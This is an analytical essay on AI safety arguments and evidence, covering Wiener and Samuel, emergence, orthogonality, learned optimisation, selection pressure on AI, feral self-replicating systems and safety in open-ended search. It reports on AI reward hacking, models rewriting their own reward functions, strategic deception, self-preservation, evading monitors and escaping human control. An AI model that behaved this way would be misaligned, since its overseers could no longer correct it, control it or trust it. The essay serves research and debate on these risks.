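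Their advice still applies. Since late 2024 there have been many examples of specification gaming by reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Agents that rewrite their own code do it too. GenProg could find a loophole only by trying random changes, but a language model can sometimes find one by reading the test. Reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit their specifications substantially more often, and letting them reason for longer seems to increase the rate a little further. Safeguards added when the models are in use reduce the behaviour but do not eliminate it.

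## The safety case against making minds by evolution and emergence

People worried about machines pursuing the wrong purpose long before anyone collected examples of specification gaming. They also disagreed about whether a machine could have a purpose its makers had not given it.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a lecture in Chicago on the dangers of automation. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, and that machines will therefore always stay under human control.

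Wiener's main example was IBM's work on programs that played checkers. These programs scored each possible move using a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning version also used the record of past games to calculate which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

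A checkers program that beats its programmer is unpredictable, but anyone can switch it off. Wiener's argument that machines can be dangerous also depended on their speed and purpose. A machine may work faster than its operators can follow, and operators who don't understand what it is doing won't know when to stop it. He compared such operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their limbs. If the machine's purpose also differs from what the operators want, it can do damage before they intervene. He concluded that people should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

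None of this requires a machine to be conscious or malicious, though Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that wouldn't sell. Another was a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. It would have to practise on war games, and if their rules for victory were wrong, it might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

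Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal that September. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He concludes that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine's output contains only what people have put in.

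Samuel may well have been right about where a machine's intentions come from, but that doesn't answer Wiener. A subsidiary intention can follow strictly from the programmer's rules and still be something the programmer would have forbidden. In one of the stories Wiener cites, a man wishes for £200 on a magic monkey's paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Samuel's point is stronger against people who expect a machine to turn on its makers, because they have to explain where the hostile aim would come from.

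Samuel returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He also noted that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because Wiener thought computers would always be severely limited. Computers then improved enormously, which removed that reason for calm. Two decades without disaster were some evidence for Samuel's view, but few of the computers in use during that time learned anything.

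Another objection is that the checkers example may not generalise far. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, aelkus lists the conditions under which Wiener thought an invention could learn to outplay its designer. The legal moves must be knowable, a clear criterion must rank them, and the player must be able to adjust its play to score higher. Checkers meets these conditions, but much of politics and business does not. aelkus also criticises Wiener's successors for imagining an adversary so adaptable that no safeguard could hold, which assumes from the start that control will fail.

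### What "emergence" leaves unexplained

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI, turned the argument against people who hoped to get intelligence without understanding it. His essay *The Futility of Emergence*, on the website Read the Sequences, objects that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, describes everything larger than a quark. Yudkowsky argued that a good explanation should lead people to expect some outcomes and not others, and that calling intelligence "emergent" does not explain it because people can make no new predictions from the label. He accepted that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because a detailed physical model supports that claim.

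That exception covers much of artificial life. Reynolds's flock emerges from three rules per bird, and anyone can change a rule and see what happens. Bedau's definition of weak emergence also excludes some things, such as the future of the square block in the Game of Life. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 critique of Yudkowsky's essay, proposes more quantifiable measures. Even "intelligence is emergent" has some content if it means that nobody has to design intelligence piece by piece. But it doesn't explain how intelligence works, and Yudkowsky was right to object when people used it as an explanation.

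*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists several ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence, such as copying the brain neuron by neuron or using a huge amount of computing power to evolve a mind. Yudkowsky conceded that evolution would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that nobody can predict a good outcome from a mind without knowing how it works. People who evolve a mind don't know how it works, so they can't rule out that it will "slaughter orphans".

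A 2012 reply on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* pointed out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand but that outperform the alternatives. Language models are now a far stronger example. These cases show that progress doesn't require understanding, but they don't show that people can predict what such systems will do.

A better reply is that people often predict things they can't explain. Doctors relied on experience to prescribe aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But experience is less reliable when new cases don't resemble old ones, as when something behaves differently under test, which Ofria's digital organisms did. A mind that knew what a test was could adapt its behavior to tests more flexibly.

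Yudkowsky's argument also lacks a reason to think that harmless minds are rare. Without one, our inability to predict what an evolved mind will do doesn't show that it is likely to do harm.

### Why a clever machine might want something else

Part of the safety case rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have counting blades of grass as its only final goal. If the thesis is true, an evolved mind will not necessarily become kind as it becomes more intelligent.

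The danger comes from combining this thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to count grass can't do so after someone switches it off, and it can count more with more equipment. This is the best answer to Samuel, because avoiding being switched off could be one of the subsidiary intentions he described, derived from a goal that looks harmless. If most possible goals would lead a capable agent to avoid being switched off, and only a few also include enough concern for people, then a mind whose goals nobody chose would probably be dangerous.

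The weak point is the inference that a mind will probably have unsafe goals because most possible goals are unsafe. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by segyges, accepts the basic orthogonality thesis as roughly correct but disputes what people build on it. The essay draws a comparison with autocorrect, which works without checking every possible option at each keystroke because there are far too many. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only ten are safe. A random draw would produce a safe goal one time in 100,000, but nobody makes minds by drawing goals at random, so the odds depend on which goals the process tends to produce.

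In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined searches, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, that produce a system with a goal of its own. The search selects systems by their results, so a system with an unintended goal can survive as long as pursuing that goal also produces good results under the conditions of the search. When conditions change, pursuing the goal may no longer produce good results. Unlike specification gaming, this can happen even when the score measures exactly what the designers want. For example, if the only round object in a robot's training rooms is the ball it must fetch, the robot may learn to fetch round things, and nobody will notice until it encounters another round object, such as an orange.

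Human evolution is the usual evidence that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, and contraception is the standard example. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual raises, plus a share for helping relatives raise theirs. But it produced people who want food, company and sex, rather than people whose main aim is to maximise that number. For most of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children, but reliable contraception lets people have sex without having children. A geneticist can understand what natural selection favoured and still take the pill. By analogy, an AI might understand what its makers were selecting for and still want something else.

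Human evolution shows that a search can produce an intelligent agent with a different goal, but one case is little evidence of how often that happens. Even this case is not clear-cut, since human desires have so far spread human genes very successfully, producing a population of more than eight billion. Developers also have advantages that natural selection lacked. They can test a system in unfamiliar conditions, examine its internal activity and retrain it. Training also adjusts a network's connections directly, while evolution could affect the brain only through genes, which leave much of what a person learns unspecified.

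Those replies are strongest for AI that developers train for a purpose and check as they go. They are weaker for researchers who hope to evolve a mind without setting a goal, as Ray hoped to evolve complex organisms, because they would give up much of what distinguishes a developer from natural selection. The analogy with human evolution therefore fits best where researchers imitate evolution most closely.

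### Selfish machines or domestic animals?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that competition between AI systems would favour dangerous ones. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reconstruct his argument before criticising it in *The Selfish Machine*. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI development meets these conditions because there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features from existing systems into new ones. Natural selection usually produces selfishness, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who return favours. Hendrycks doubted that advanced AI systems would have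 such reasons to be altruistic towards people, and concluded that the most selfish and dominant systems would prevail.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became gentle and obedient as a result. They argue that Hendrycks's premise that natural selection produces selfishness holds for blind selection, but his evidence that AI undergoes natural selection relies on a definition broad enough to include breeding.

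On one definition, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and today's AI meets that definition. Developers decided what to build after GPT-4. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, which makes the process even less like natural selection.

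This is a strong reply to the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone lead to selfish machines. It is less reassuring about safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality. Competing companies might also end up with AI that none of them intended.

An AI might also realise what its developers were selecting for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI with a selfish reason to hide is already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. They add that, for the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers successfully selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

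Ofria's experiment gives at least some reason for concern, because his organisms had no selfish motives yet evolved ways around his test for fast replication over many generations. But the organisms did copy themselves, and better tests were enough to stop them, so the experiment doesn't show that developers would fail. Deception could also start from a goal that an AI picked up in training, as in the argument from contraception. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, but admit that this would be a small consolation after a catastrophe.

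They agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed freely, and blind selection could then favour the ones that were hardest to remove. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case the selection would not be blind.

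In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that something like this might happen soon. Steels's wall-following robot had featured in the debate over emergence. The paper's abstract, on The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as fit, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

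Some researchers expect evolvable AI to change much faster than living things. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Stuff gives their example of a language model that works out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code to supply them. Evolvable AI would not need human-level intelligence to do harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their concern that self-replicating systems would eventually divert energy and computing power that people need. They recommend keeping the reproduction of AI under complete, centralised human control.

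In his response, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the evolutionary approach and agrees that the debate pays too much attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence. He also replied in the journal that published the original paper, calling evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat" in his title (quoted in prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*). The two sides therefore disagree largely about how close AI is to reproducing without human control, and both think losing that control would be dangerous.

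The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) raises the possibility that people and AI might evolve together and become a single evolutionary individual, much as separate cells once combined to form complex ones. Selection would then be less likely to favour AI at people's expense, though people might have little independence left.

### What tests of AI systems have found

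Experiments can test several of these premises. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would carry over to the real world. They rated each study on each question as reasonable, warranting caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

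A single rating of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautious ratings made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the results pointed, and mostly reasonable ratings would have replaced "weakly" with "highly". Uuk and colleagues then combined the judgements for each property. Some studies bore on several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all:

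| Property | Assessments | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
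| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The dispute about feral AI depends on autonomous replication, which is labeled speculative because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Neither study showed a system sustaining itself without help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

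The evidence for goal misgeneralisation, the property that the contraception example is supposed to illustrate, is also thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed only one study of it and thought its results might reflect random or inconsistent behaviour. They had similar doubts about self-preservation. In one study of 16 models, the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given without any drive to preserve themselves.

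The evidence on reward hacking is harder to dismiss. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

Uuk and colleagues warn that weak findings do not refute the theoretical arguments. They assessed models released up to mid-2025, and a behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. Some realistic tests would also be irresponsible, such as releasing a model on the internet to see whether it can replicate, so researchers may get good evidence of that ability only after it has done harm. Both points are fair, but they don't make the theory more likely to be true. If anything, the choice of studies favoured the theory, because the reviewers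 prioritised influential work, and striking positive results attract more attention.

The review assessed each property separately and did not estimate their combined effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it with newer models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A low score on any one of these keeps the product low. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.04.

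Huang and colleagues compared these totals with the models' behavior in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective undetected by a monitoring program. Models with higher totals failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. The result suggests that the component tests measure something consistent. It is weaker evidence about the real world, because the researchers built the simulated cases around the same components they had scored.

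### Which arguments apply to artificial life

Uuk and colleagues say that developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that definition, Ray arguably lost control of Tierra on its first night. However, the review concentrates on systems that seek power and resist correction. It sets aside those that are merely unpredictable, which are the subject of most work in artificial life.

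Tierra did meet some of the premises better than any commercial AI system. Its organisms copied themselves and nobody chose which ones survived, so by Boudry and Friederich's test they were feral from the start. Selection soon produced parasites and cheaters, as one would expect from Hendrycks's argument, and it worked faster than Ray could follow. But the organisms had no information about Ray or his laptop, and nothing they did in the soup could hurt anyone, so Ray could take as long as he liked to work out what had happened.

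The arguments about hidden goals and deception apply to agents that can form plans, understand something of their own situation and act on the world, so they have little force against Tierra, Sims's creatures or the robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. Yudkowsky's complaint about emergence is mostly about how people explained such systems, and it gives no reason to think the programs were dangerous. Wiener's argument, which doesn't assume an intelligent machine, fits Tay better than it fits most artificial life, because Tay was posting in public before Microsoft's staff could judge what it had learned.

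The selection argument doesn't require intelligence either, and it is strongest against artificial life outside a closed simulation. The internet worm of 1988 had no motives, so it would score zero under Huang and colleagues' formula, yet it disrupted thousands of computers even though it could not evolve. In 1990, Farmer and Belin feared a program that could both spread and evolve, and Ray kept his organisms in a simulated computer partly to avoid creating one.

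## Creativity against control: safety analysis of open-ended search

Researchers who later promoted open-endedness as a route to advanced AI at first wrote less about danger than Ray had. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) presented the subject to general readers as a neglected grand challenge for science and gave AI safety a few hopeful sentences. Safety researchers were trying to express human values as a mathematical objective. The three suggested that it might be easier to find out what conditions make such values evolve, and to create a world "in which gentle cooperation naturally flourishes".

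Evolution produced both human kindness and human cruelty, and in Tierra it produced cheaters that lived off cooperators. Anyone who tried to evolve good values in an artificial world would still need to know which values they wanted, at least well enough to notice when the wrong ones were evolving.

### A runaway process

Jeff Clune, who had introduced MAP-Elites with Mouret, was much more worried. In ordinary machine learning, people design a neural network's architecture, learning algorithm and training environment. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn all three, in the hope that general AI would eventually emerge. Clune wrote that such a project is "by definition, attempting to create a runaway process" that leads to intelligence superior to our own.

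Clune wanted a runaway process that would invent new challenges and agents that could meet them, because evolution on Earth is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. The search would be undirected, but it could still be contained.

Clune feared, among other things, that success might come suddenly. A researcher might add the last missing ingredient to a program that had never done much, go to bed, and wake up to find that the program had created sentient life. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he considered it far more conceivable with open-ended search than with a program trained to recognise images or play Go.

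Clune also expected less control over the values of the resulting AI. Competition "red in tooth and claw" might favour violence and deception, and an organisation that believed, rightly or not, that such competition was the fastest method would have a reason to use it. The AI would probably be a black box, although Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks might become so hard to understand that the difference hardly mattered. Clune was also concerned that the agents might suffer during the search, as animals have during evolution.

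Clune published anyway, reasoning that technology usually does more good than harm, that people can prepare for a danger they know about, and that society would surely take this path if it proved the fastest. The last reason fits poorly with Clune's complaint that hardly anyone was working on the approach. When so few people are working on it, an essay urging others to join can affect how soon it succeeds. Clune did ask researchers in the area to work on safety too.

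### Three aims that can come apart

The following year Clune returned to the subject with two colleagues from Uber. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, believed theirs was the first paper to examine how open-ended search relates to the problems that AI safety researchers study. They distinguish what the experimenter hopes for, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. To illustrate this, they treat biological evolution as if somebody had started it in order to produce beneficial intelligence:

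| Level | Meaning | In biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the experimenter hopes to get, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search actually favours | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other things people want |

In a directed search, experimenters usually base the reward directly on the result they want. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. The reward may describe the desired result poorly, as it did when Sims rewarded speed and got falling towers, but it is at least an attempt to describe it.

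An open-ended search usually has no description of the result the experimenter wants. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence by rewarding only survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive in such a search a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will lead to something the experimenter wants. They compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products. Because this influence is indirect, they expect safety to be harder to achieve than in directed search.

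When the search produces agents that can learn, their incentives add a further gap. Hunger made people seek food when it was scarce, but according to the paper, more people in rich countries today die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

### When departing from the incentive is good

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between what a search rewards and what its agents want can be desirable, though most safety researchers treat it as a fault. They suggest that human reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and that people then used it to question the value of their own desires and build institutions that serve other ends. A society that maximised reproduction would eliminate love, justice and creativity wherever they were inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans managed to "transcend" the incentive that produced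 them.

The argument conflicts with the usual plan for alignment, which is to find an objective that captures human preferences and keep the AI pursuing it. In the standard cautionary tale, a superintelligent machine turns the planet into paperclips. The machine might understand that paperclips are trivial and still go on making them. If it could set aside its original goal, as people did with reproduction, it might stop.

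But people use human standards when they approve of humanity's departure from the incentive to reproduce. An AI that dropped its makers' incentives might likewise approve of the result by its own standards. The makers would then be in the position of natural selection, but unlike natural selection, they have interests that could be harmed. The human case is evidence that such a departure can be good for those who depart, but not that it would be good for the makers.

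A couple who use contraception to have more time for music are acting on their own desires, so the human case doesn't show an agent overriding its own incentives either. The couple may still be pursuing things evolution made them care about, even though their choice departs from what evolution selected for. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other desire to act on.

Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, accepting that the orthogonality thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. But they note that if moral realism is true, and some ethical rules are objective facts, capable agents might reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Even then, an agent might recognise a moral fact without being motivated to act on it.

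Their claim is more persuasive if it concerns agents that depart from their explicit incentive towards the ideal objective. When the incentive is only a rough guess at how to get something good, an agent that follows it to the letter may do worse than one that doesn't. Alignment researchers would mostly agree. The remaining disagreement is about how to close the gap between the incentive and the ideal objective. Hoping that the agents will close it themselves is risky unless someone can predict which way they will depart.

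### Experiments on steering a search

Some of the paper's proposed experiments would help with that. One starts from a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that evolution probably would not produce human-level intelligence again if life's tape were replayed. An experimenter can do the replaying on a computer by running a search for a fixed time, copying its whole state into several separate runs and giving each run different random numbers from then on. How far the runs diverge shows how much the outcome depends on later accidents.

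This experiment could also measure danger directly. If an experimenter makes 20 copies and finds a forbidden kind of agent in three of them, a rough estimate of the risk is 15 per cent, even if the runs differ in every detail. If none of the 20 copies produced such an agent, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The method requires a system whose entire state can be saved, which is easy for a program like Tierra and much harder for one that interacts with people or the internet.

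In another proposed experiment, a second program would learn to set the incentives of an open-ended search, trying to steer it toward an outcome that the experimenter has described exactly. This assumes that such a description is possible, but it would show how far anyone can steer such a search.

The selective discovery proposal uses a grid of niches, as in MAP-Elites. The experimenter lists some niches to fill with high-scoring solutions and others where the search must never find one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest trying it with a program that evolves recognisable images, which might have to produce good pictures of dogs without ever producing a good picture of a wolf. An algorithm that modelled the similarity between the two could breed from images of other animals when its dogs began to look too much like wolves. It would have to do this before it produced a good picture of a wolf,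 since even one would count as failure.

They also describe a simpler version for novelty search, in which the search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, robots crashed in new places before they learned to steer. A search that forbids crashes can't build on those behaviours and has to find other intermediate steps. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of the safety constraint, either in extra computing time or in behaviours the search never reaches.

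The paper's evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment made foxes tame within 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone worse. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused havoc without solving the problem they were meant to fix. Once the toads were loose, nobody could choose which ones reproduced, as the breeders had with the foxes. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations.

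### Safety as part of the specification

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues defined open-endedness as novelty plus learnability and devoted a section of their paper to safety. They wrote that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together. They also regarded safety problems as practical failings. A system that nobody can direct might generate obscure theorems or useless proteins, so being able to steer it would make it more useful as well as safer.

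They also worried that two open-ended systems might interact in a way that leaves neither open-ended. They argued that if such failures are impossible to foresee, people need arrangements that get better at handling failures as they occur. This is sensible for failures people survive and learn from, but it does not protect against a first failure that is catastrophic.

### From novelty to safety certificates that expire

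Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, arguing that open-ended AI needs dedicated safety work before anyone deploys it. They posted the paper in February 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Their formal argument borrows the novelty condition from Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops studying a system after t artefacts will always find later ones that are harder to predict. They then assume that a lower loss means the observer gave the artefact a higher probability. Writing P(t, T) for the probability that this observer gives to artefact T, they conclude:

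```
for every t and every T > t,
there is a T' > T with  E[P(t, T')] < E[P(t, T)]
```

There is always a less probable artefact still to come. If so, nobody can tell at the start whether everything the system produces will be safe.

The last step contains a small error, because the observer's average loss can rise even when the average probability the observer gave to the design that appears also rises. Suppose the 20th artefact will be one of four equally likely designs, and the observer gives each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. The 30th will be one particular design with probability 1/2, or one of 32 others with probability 1/64 each, and the observer again gives each design its correct probability. The loss is 1 bit in the first case and 6 bits in the second, so the average loss is 3.5 bits and the 30th artefact is harder to predict. Yet the average probability given to the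 design that appears rises from 0.25 to about 0.258. Measuring unpredictability by the loss itself repairs the argument, but the conclusion then only restates the novelty condition.

In a safety test, an observer estimates risk from the artefacts seen so far. Sheth and colleagues treat a good result as valid only for a limited time, because the system keeps changing. After 100 artefacts, for instance, an observer might estimate the risk from the next 50 at below 1 per cent but have no assurance about the 200th. They argue that guarantees about a system's goals also go out of date, because those goals may change as the system evolves. This second claim doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, since a system could keep producing new bridge designs without any change in its goals.

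There is some evidence that assurances do lapse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which describes itself as the first empirical study of the problem, found that self-modifying AI agents can develop undesirable preferences or drift from their original safety principles. The study covers a range of typical risks, so it shows that such drift happens but not how common it is.

### Unpredictable in detail, predictable in harm

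Whether unpredictable artefacts make a system's safety unpredictable depends on what kinds of artefact the system can produce. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended. During training it produced a series of Go strategies that surprised expert players and that the experts could learn from. Nobody could have predicted the details of the next strategy, but it was predictable that it would be a way of playing Go and therefore harmless.

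Sheth and colleagues use a different example, a system that makes ever more novel scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus. Their argument works much better here because the range of possible artefacts includes terrible ones, and a drive for novelty pushes the system towards areas nobody has checked. But the novelty condition doesn't describe that range or what people or machines can do with a discovery before anyone reviews it, and these are the sources of the danger.

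Predictability is not a sign of safety either. A chemist might correctly guess which molecule a system will propose next without knowing that it is poisonous.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, novelty depends on the observer's choice of loss function. Someone who scores predictions of AlphaGo's moves finds it novel, but someone who scores only predictions of whether its next strategy will injure anybody is never surprised and has nothing to learn. AlphaGo isn't open-ended to that second observer. This helps locate the problem in Sheth and colleagues' argument, because they show that a system is unpredictable under one loss function and then draw a conclusion about another.

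They might reply that they define safety differently, as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks. They chose this definition because, they say, open-ended systems do things nobody specified, so their errors can't be listed in advance. On this definition, unpredictability counts against safety because it makes risks harder to assess. But AlphaGo would still be safe, because the risk from a Go strategy is easy to assess.

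### An observer who keeps watching

The formal argument is also about an observer who stops learning at time t. A real overseer can keep watching, and the learnability condition requires that studying more artefacts improves predictions of any given later one. An overseer who can halt the system mainly needs to predict the next artefact after studying all the earlier ones, and the two conditions don't determine how accurate that prediction would be.

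The coin-driven counter that meets both conditions shows why. Heads adds a step to the total and tails subtracts one. Suppose the observer knows the size of every step but not the result of the next toss. Whatever rule sets the sizes, predictions get worse further ahead and better with more study, so the counter is both novel and learnable. Yet the expected squared error for the next value can stay level, rise or fall:

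| Size of the nth step | Error on the 10th value, after seeing nine | Error on the 100th value, after seeing 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

An open-ended system may therefore become harder or easier to supervise from one step to the next. If the errors stay small, the overseer can keep renewing the safety certificate before it expires. If the errors grow as in the second row, each certificate covers less than the last, and the overseer may have to inspect every artefact before anyone uses it.

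Learnability doesn't guarantee adequate supervision, because an error can fall from 1,000 to 999 and still be enormous. A system that people could no longer learn from would stop counting as open-ended to them, but it would keep running. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition and also worry about artefacts that people cannot judge. The definition and the worry are consistent, since people can keep learning a little from things they mostly don't understand.

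### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which the system produces artefacts, novelty is how original each one is, and safety is keeping to constraints set beforehand. This definition of safety differs from the risk-management one they gave earlier, and it assumes that somebody can write useful constraints in advance. They say that drug discovery should give up speed, games and art can give up some safety, and self-driving vehicles should give up novelty.

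The claim varies in strength. According to the first version's text, improving two of the three "often compromises the third", but according to its diagram caption, a system cannot have all three. In the final version, the claim is that improving two necessarily makes the third worse. Neither version has an equation connecting the three quantities, and the examples show what people might prefer in each field, not what is possible.

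Speed and novelty trade off against safety if reviewing time is fixed and unchecked artefacts are risky. Suppose a team has 40 hours a day to check artefacts and each takes two hours, so the team can check 20 a day. If the system speeds up to 40 a day, half go unchecked. If it stays at 20 but the artefacts become so unfamiliar that each takes four hours to check, half also go unchecked.

That is a limit on resources, and people can sometimes relax it by hiring reviewers or building better tools. In some fields it hardly applies. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line works the same way however original the proof is, so a system could produce more proofs, and stranger ones, without more false ones getting through. AlphaGo was also fast and inventive without endangering anyone. The trilemma is a reasonable warning for projects that depend on human review, but Sheth and colleagues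 assert it as a general law without deriving it.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) proposes a different trilemma: a society of AI agents that improve by interacting with one another cannot simultaneously keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. "Isolated" here means that no human corrections get in, whereas Ray's reserve was isolated to keep organisms from getting out. The paper concludes that "safety cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity" in a closed loop. This trilemma has a more obvious solution than the triangle does, which is to let people intervene.

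### Remedies, and the case for waiting

Most of Sheth and colleagues' remedies are forms of continuing oversight. In a hierarchical scheme, a monitor that uses few resources checks every artefact and passes suspicious ones to reviewers that use more. If the monitor correctly clears 90 in every 100 artefacts, the same reviewers can keep up with a system ten times as fast, which again suggests that the triangle depends on the tools available. But reviewers never see what the monitor misses. Ofria's digital organisms evolved ways past an automatic test without intending to, and a system that keeps whatever its monitor approves could evolve ways past the monitor too.

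Sheth and colleagues also suggest using open-ended AI as the overseer, or running a second system that searches for harmful artefacts before the main one reaches them. Such a search might find dangers that people would miss, but it could also miss simple ones. Hughes and colleagues point out that researchers beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with strategies that amateurs can learn, and conclude that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Even a system that has made many impressive discoveries may therefore have left some possibilities unexplored.

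Other remedies restrict the search itself. One would limit how far each new artefact can differ from earlier ones. A fixed permitted region would eventually leave the system little new to find, but if the region moves with each approved artefact, 100 permitted steps can take the system up to 100 times as far as a single step. A complexity budget would keep artefacts simple enough for people to understand, and fixed rules would exclude some actions altogether.

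One objection to these limits is that too much caution will stifle the inventiveness that makes open-ended systems worth building. Sheth and colleagues accept that constraints cut off part of the search, but reply that the system can still explore the rest freely. Whether that is enough depends on what the excluded part contains. Selective discovery would test this by measuring what a search loses when it must avoid certain niches.

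Nothing in the novelty condition prevents an operator from limiting what an open-ended system can reach or from switching it off. Yet Sheth and colleagues write of such systems' "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability", as if the two went together. This wording invites the objection that safety measures are futile. They respond that rules can prevent some failures even if they cannot prevent all of them. A better response is to call the systems unpredictable without also calling them inherently uncontrollable.

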